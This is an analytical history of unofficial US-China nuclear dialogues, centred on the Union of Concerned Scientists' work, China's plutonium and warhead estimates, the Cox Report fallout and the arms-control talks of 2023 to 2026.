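Kulacki's main evidence about the military's thinking was *The Science of Second Artillery Operations*, a classified Chinese textbook from 2003. He told the Carnegie audience that it clearly describes a small force that China keeps off alert and would use only in retaliation. This matched China's public pledge of no first use, but Kulacki thought Americans were more suspicious of the pledge because the dialogues and the military texts used different language.

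The textbook is stronger evidence than a diplomat's statement because its authors wrote it for their own officers. But it records what the military taught in 2003, and China's leaders could order something else in a war.

UCS later used the same book to question the belief that China planned to open a war by attacking American satellites. *China's ASAT Program* (2014) included a partial translation and concluded that the book's authors valued satellites as a military asset and did not treat space as a means of attack. UCS called this evidence "not definitive". The satellite test came only four years after the textbook, so either the policy changed quickly or the programme was already under way and the book did not cover it. For the years after 2007, the analysts who expected China to threaten satellites had the better evidence.

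### The 2018 forecast

UCS combined its work on fissile material with its reading of Chinese policy in *China's Nuclear Force*, a report on the whole arsenal. In it, Kulacki (2018) argued that the limits of China's modernisation programme "guarantee an overwhelming US superiority", even if the United States did nothing. The report had no Chinese co-author, although its plutonium figure came from Zhang's work for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts.

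Kulacki started from an estimate that China had 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, give or take 0.6, which at 4 to 6 kilograms per warhead would be enough for 380 to 880 warheads. The United States had about 4,480 at the time. China had also carried out only 45 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so it had fewer proven warhead designs, and these were heavier. Kulacki wrote that China was improving its missiles but was not making more fissile material or testing new warheads. He recommended a cut-off treaty and the test-ban treaty to keep production and testing from resuming.

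China's stockpile has since grown much faster than the "steady but slow" pace Kulacki described. The US Defense Department estimated it in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 by mid-2024, and it forecasts more than 1,000 by 2035. Judged narrowly, the 2018 report has not been proved wrong, because 600 warheads is within Kulacki's range and even 1,000 would be less than a quarter of the American total he gave. But he was too confident that China would not try to build as many warheads as he had shown it could, and a reader in 2018 would not have expected the stockpile to triple within a few years.

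UCS still uses China's supply of fissile material to assess forecasts of its arsenal. In *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program?*, Rust and a UCS colleague argue that China's past production cannot supply the more than 1,000 warheads the Pentagon forecasts. The Pentagon expects the extra plutonium to come from China's new fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume and run on uranium fuel from Russia. Rust calls it misleading to say, as one American official did, that Russia is "literally" fuelling China's weapons programme.

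Rust is right if Zhang's figures are correct, but the 5.2 tonnes estimated by Swegle and Yeaw would be enough for more than 1,000 warheads with no new production. So would the 5 tonnes at the top of UCS's own 2003 range, if each warhead used 4 kilograms.

China may also have other sources of material. In a projection for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, Zhang found that China's civil nuclear plants could give it enough for thousands more bombs by 2030, according to the center's *How Much Nuclear Weapons Material Might China Make?* There is also some doubt about whether the old military reactor at Guangyuan is still shut. *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports signs that the reactor may have run again in the past decade, or that China had prepared it to run, but describes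 this as highly uncertain.

Although none of this shows that China has decided to use civil plutonium in weapons, the old stock limits China only as long as it chooses not to add to it. Wright recognised this in 2011, when he wrote that some Chinese officials were probably arguing for keeping open the option of new production in case American missile defences made a larger arsenal necessary. His warning has proved more accurate than the guarantee UCS offered in 2018.

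## Keeping contact through political ruptures

In June 1989 Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and the talks between the US National Academy of Sciences and China's weapons scientists lapsed until 1991. Contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories resumed sooner. The head of the Los Alamos weapons programme had to postpone a 1989 trip to China's nuclear test site but went in June 1990, according to Hecker. Young researchers hardly stopped meeting. Small Chinese delegations still came to the Summer Symposium, beginning three months after the killings, though UCS did not yet have a leading role in it.

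### The laboratories and the Cox Report

The next break, in 1999, lasted much longer. It ended the lab-to-lab programme, in which the US Energy Department's weapons laboratories worked with CAEP and other Chinese institutes. UCS had no part in that programme.

When Hecker took a Los Alamos team to CAEP's main site in October 1994, the Chinese scientists proposed joint research in fields such as shock waves, laser fusion and computational physics. They also said they hoped to carry out a few more nuclear tests before a ban. Hecker did not know at the time that CAEP conducted a test that same week, while its director, Hu Side, was hosting the Americans.

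Washington approved the cooperation, but the State Department limited it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials because officials worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The main event was a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine technologies for guarding and tracking nuclear materials. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with the weapons scientists because of the limits.

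Meanwhile, a House committee led by Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held information on seven American warheads. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced of them. Its findings, known as the Cox Report, caused an uproar in March 1999, when the *New York Times* described a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later, the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with passing secrets to China, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

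The spying was real, although the committee probably overstated what China did with the results. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of Central Intelligence in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, but had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged a separate assessment of the laboratories' contacts with China, because those contacts might have value for safety and non-proliferation. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, though as a former director he has a reputation to defend.

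The two sides disagree about who ended the programme. In *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a collection by American and Chinese participants in nuclear dialogues, the retired Chinese general Yao Yunzhu writes that the Americans halted it. According to Hecker, Congress and US agencies strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government then ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories.

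By January 2004 Hu Side wanted to resume cooperation. He told Hecker that General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw the weapons programme, needed a letter from a senior Energy Department official stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the department's nuclear security agency, favoured resuming and tried several times to get such a letter approved. He could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", which would have contradicted the Cox Report. The Obama administration did not put the words in writing either.

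The two adjectives blocked cooperation for so long because Qian was asking the Americans to help clear his colleagues' names. Hu explained that the report had done great damage in China too, where much of the public believed that the country's celebrated bomb designers had depended on stolen secrets. Even some of the designers' families and friends believed it. The demand continued after the programme ended. In his 2020 chapter for *Taking Stock*, Li Bin asked for political assurance that nuclear dialogues in general were "legal and mutually beneficial".

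### Why unofficial contact survived

Qian's condition applied to the American laboratories and not to universities or private groups. CAEP kept meeting with the National Academy's committee and with academics such as the Stanford political scientist John Lewis. Fudan University hosted UCS's symposium in 1999, the year of the Cox Report.

Chinese rules made it easier for scientists outside government to keep contact. In 1994 a Chinese physicist who arranged many of the early visits advised Hecker to come either as a scientist and deal with CAEP directly, or as an official and deal with the defence science commission, but never to mix the two. Hecker later learned that CAEP's director could approve foreign visits and scientific collaborations himself, and needed higher permission only when foreign officials were involved. This made contact easier for a group like UCS, which took no government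 money and spoke for no government. Hecker gained the same advantage in 2005, when he moved to Stanford and could work with Hu and IAPCM again.

Unofficial status gave less protection against restrictions imposed by China itself. After 2013 China severely limited foreign travel by its nuclear specialists, so Hecker's group had to hold nearly all its workshops in Beijing.

A conference in Hangzhou in October 2014 gives a good idea of what such meetings could still cover. IAPCM and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, drew up the agenda. UCS contributed indirectly: Kulacki reported on the conference, and many participants had once attended the Summer Symposium.

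Chinese and American technical experts presented early work on how to verify any treaty limiting warheads. Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real warhead and keep track of it, but no country will let them see how it works, so the experts were developing ways to do this without revealing the design. Kulacki pointed out that American analysts who accused China of refusing to discuss arms cuts seemed unaware that people in its weapons laboratories had long been working with Americans to prepare for such talks.

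Reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel, was a more immediate concern. Japanese speakers described their country's programme as a colossal economic failure that had left Japan with a huge stock of plutonium and suspicious neighbours. Speakers from a Chinese state nuclear company insisted that China's reprocessing and fast breeder reactors would stay experimental for the foreseeable future. Kulacki took this as a sign that China was having second thoughts, but China has since pursued newer breeder reactors that now worry the Pentagon.

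The Chinese speakers said China was modernising its missiles to survive a first strike and get past American defences. One described the relationship as an "asymmetric stability" that rested on the United States having far more weapons. The imbalance is still large, but it has shrunk. China now has about 620 warheads, according to Kristensen and Korda's *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. The speakers may well have described the policy of 2014 accurately, but they could not commit their leaders to keeping it.

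### The track 1.5 dialogue

The largest unofficial channel depended on American government money. Between 2004 and 2019 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, spent about $5 million on 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. That is roughly seven times what the MacArthur Foundation gave IAPCM from 1988 to 2005. UCS did not run or fund the dialogue, and nobody from UCS is listed as a participant in a 2020 workshop that reviewed it.

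The Beijing meetings grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80, including serving officers, diplomats and weapons scientists. The meetings became more important because official talks kept failing. In April 2008 the two defence ministries held a seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon. They had agreed on a second, but China postponed it later that year after the United States approved an arms sale to Taiwan, and it never took place.

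Roberts, a former Pentagon official who took part in most of the meetings, thinks the meetings worked best in the middle years. By about 2009, however, participants had compiled a long list of each country's misperceptions of the other and found that neither country's leaders seemed interested in correcting them. The Chinese kept asking whether Washington accepted "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could always hit back at the other with nuclear weapons, while the Americans kept asking for official talks, and neither side liked the answers it got.

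Roberts gives several reasons why the agency stopped paying in 2019. The meetings were producing fewer new insights, fewer senior Chinese officers were coming, and the agency wanted the money for talks among American allies. The main grievance was that China still refused an official dialogue. Washington had warned it would not accept the unofficial one as a permanent substitute, and some officials felt it had to follow through.

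Yao puts more blame on the Trump administration. China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting because the United States had imposed sanctions on a Chinese military department and its chief. American visas became harder to get, and several Chinese participants reported harassment at US airports. The visa problems and reported harassment help to explain the falling attendance that the Americans cited as a reason to end the dialogue. Ending it achieved little as a way of pressuring Beijing, since the official arms-control talks Washington wanted did not take place until November 2023.

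### The talks of 2023 and 2024

Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control department, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, for those talks in Washington. They issued no joint statement. A senior American official complained afterwards that the talks had revealed nothing new about China's forces. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024), Kulacki suggests that the Chinese were disappointed too, because they saw no sign that the United States would stop treating China as a strategic competitor.

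Four months later, specialists from both countries met in Shanghai for track II talks organised by David Santoro, president of Pacific Forum. Hu Side led the Chinese team of 17. Linton Brooks, who had tried twenty years earlier to write the letter Hu needed, was due to lead the Americans but could not make the trip. Santoro told Reuters that the Chinese had promised China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, and had said it was not seeking to match the American arsenal. The Chinese also insisted, over American objections, on a 90-minute session for young scholars. Kulacki saw this as an investment in future negotiations.

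UCS reported on the Shanghai meeting but is not known to have had any other role in it. A longtime Chinese participant told UCS that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race was gone, which he blamed on the United States. Others were less gloomy but not encouraging.

In July 2024 China suspended the official talks. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, cited American arms sales to Taiwan and other, unspecified actions that had damaged trust and "seriously compromised" the political atmosphere. Reuters described the decision as a protest against the arms sales. Kulacki argued that Lin was also referring to trade restrictions, American military activity near China and the whole policy of competition. He thought it highly likely that the Shanghai participants' discouraging views, which senior officials received in summary, had contributed to the decision.

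The first half of Kulacki's explanation is persuasive because it follows from what Lin said. The second half is a guess, and the history of the track 1.5 dialogue is evidence against it. According to Roberts, the Chinese experts had apparently all advised the Communist Party to accept an earlier American offer of official talks, and the Party refused. Its leaders overruled their specialists then, so they may not have needed their advice in 2024. China had also broken off nuclear meetings over Taiwan arms sales in 2008 and over sanctions in 2018, so the official reason is consistent with its past behavior.

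### Contacts in 2025 and 2026

Official talks had not resumed by the summer of 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February, and the Trump administration pressed for a new one that would include China. Experts at a March briefing saw little chance of this in the short term, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). President Trump visited Beijing in May and told reporters on the way home that he had raised "denuclearization" with President Xi, as Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In July, Hecker said military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters was essentially nonexistent.

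In 2025 and 2026, UCS's visible work on China was commentary. Kulacki wrote about nuclear testing, and Rust wrote about China's first white paper on arms control in twenty years. Rust also wrote about the Beijing summit in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* (2026). There is no clear public record of UCS staff visiting China or meeting with Chinese specialists in those years, although such meetings often go unannounced.

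The most substantial of these pieces is Rust's *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (2025). It discusses an argument by Wu Riqiang, the former missile engineer now at Tsinghua. Wu thinks China has relied on secrecy because its small force might not survive an attack. He expects a larger force to make China more confident, and so more willing to reassure other countries and discuss ways of reducing nuclear risks. Rust concludes that the United States may be gaining a chance to talk with China just when others fear it is losing one. This prediction is plausible, but China's arsenal has grown for several years without yet producing such a change, and Wu's argument includes no estimate of how large it must become first.

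Other organisations have kept meeting. In July 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a Harvard project and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences held a track II dialogue, after which the American delegation briefed the State Department. Peach (2026) reports in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* that Chinese participants said people in China now saw the existing arsenal as too small even for minimum deterrence. Eleven years earlier in Hangzhou, their counterparts had seemed content with a much smaller arsenal.

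A narrower channel deals with the protection of nuclear materials, the subject of the old lab-to-lab programme. NTI and two Chinese organisations held a track II dialogue on it on 28 and 29 July 2026, at a training centre near Beijing that the US and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier (NTI 2026). The group has met several times since 2018. The National Academy's dialogue with the Chinese Scientists' Group was also still running in 2020.

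### Objections to unofficial dialogue

Critics have long complained that the Chinese participants just repeat their government's position. This was largely true in the first few rounds of the track 1.5 dialogue. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, recalls mostly "pre-cooked talking points" from the Chinese side and says it took several years to reach a real discussion.

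But the Americans did eventually hear things that a Chinese spokesperson would not have told them. In 2008 the Chinese experts disclosed that their leaders had held a high-level review of whether to keep, abandon or attach conditions to their no-first-use pledge. They also argued in front of the Americans about how large a force China needed. Some thought deterrence required the ability to land thousands of weapons on the United States, while others thought it was enough for Americans to fear that one might get through. They were less candid about arms control, on which Roberts notes that they were still making the same arguments in the last years of the dialogue as in the 1990s.

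The charge that the dialogues produced neither openness about China's forces nor lasting official negotiations is harder to answer. Santoro says it is impossible to know what effect they really had. He maintains that both countries gained, and that the United States had particular reason to value the meetings because China publishes so little. Santoro runs such dialogues for a living, but he is frank about their limits. He notes that close ties between American and Russian experts did nothing to stop the collapse of relations between their governments, and he thinks it almost pointless to revive the Chinese dialogues unless both sides treat official talks as the goal. Chinese participants in the 2020 review thought this was too much to ask, and that Washington had discarded a useful channel in pursuit of official talks it could not get.

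The security objection has the most political force in Washington. In 2021 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *China's Nuclear Forces*, advised Congress to order a review of Chinese universities that have research or training arrangements with CAEP and a second weapons institute. The review would examine whether American universities were passing useful knowledge to the weapons programme through these Chinese universities, and would list academic partnerships in relevant fields. The commission was concerned with scientific research rather than arms-control meetings, and it also recommended funding a diplomatic strategy that included continued efforts to draw China into arms-control talks.

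UCS had few secrets to lose, since its analysts work from published data. But Hecker believes that Chinese weapons scientists came to America less for particular secrets than to learn how American laboratories train people and organise research, and that they rebuilt CAEP partly on that model. If he is right, protecting classified papers would not have prevented the most valuable transfer of knowledge. This is a serious argument for care over joint work in weapons-related physics, but it applies much less to teaching a young physicist to estimate plutonium stocks or assess a treaty.

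Chinese participants have their own complaint, that Washington listens and then changes nothing. An article published by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, goes too far in stating that the United States "never took Chinese concerns seriously". Yao, who had no reason to flatter the Americans, found the Obama administration's attention to Chinese concerns encouraging.

Still, Roberts largely concedes the point about results. He writes that American policy did not adapt to what the dialogues revealed, and that Washington never worked out an arms-control offer that might have attracted China. On missile defence, American policy moved in the opposite direction. American officials had assured China for years that the system was meant to stop only limited attacks, but Congress then removed the word "limited" from the law.

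The question of mutual vulnerability also remains open. Rust argues that the United States should acknowledge it because it already exists. American participants told their Chinese counterparts that Washington had not done so because some policymakers feared Party leaders would see this as appeasement and act more aggressively in a crisis, expecting the United States to back down.
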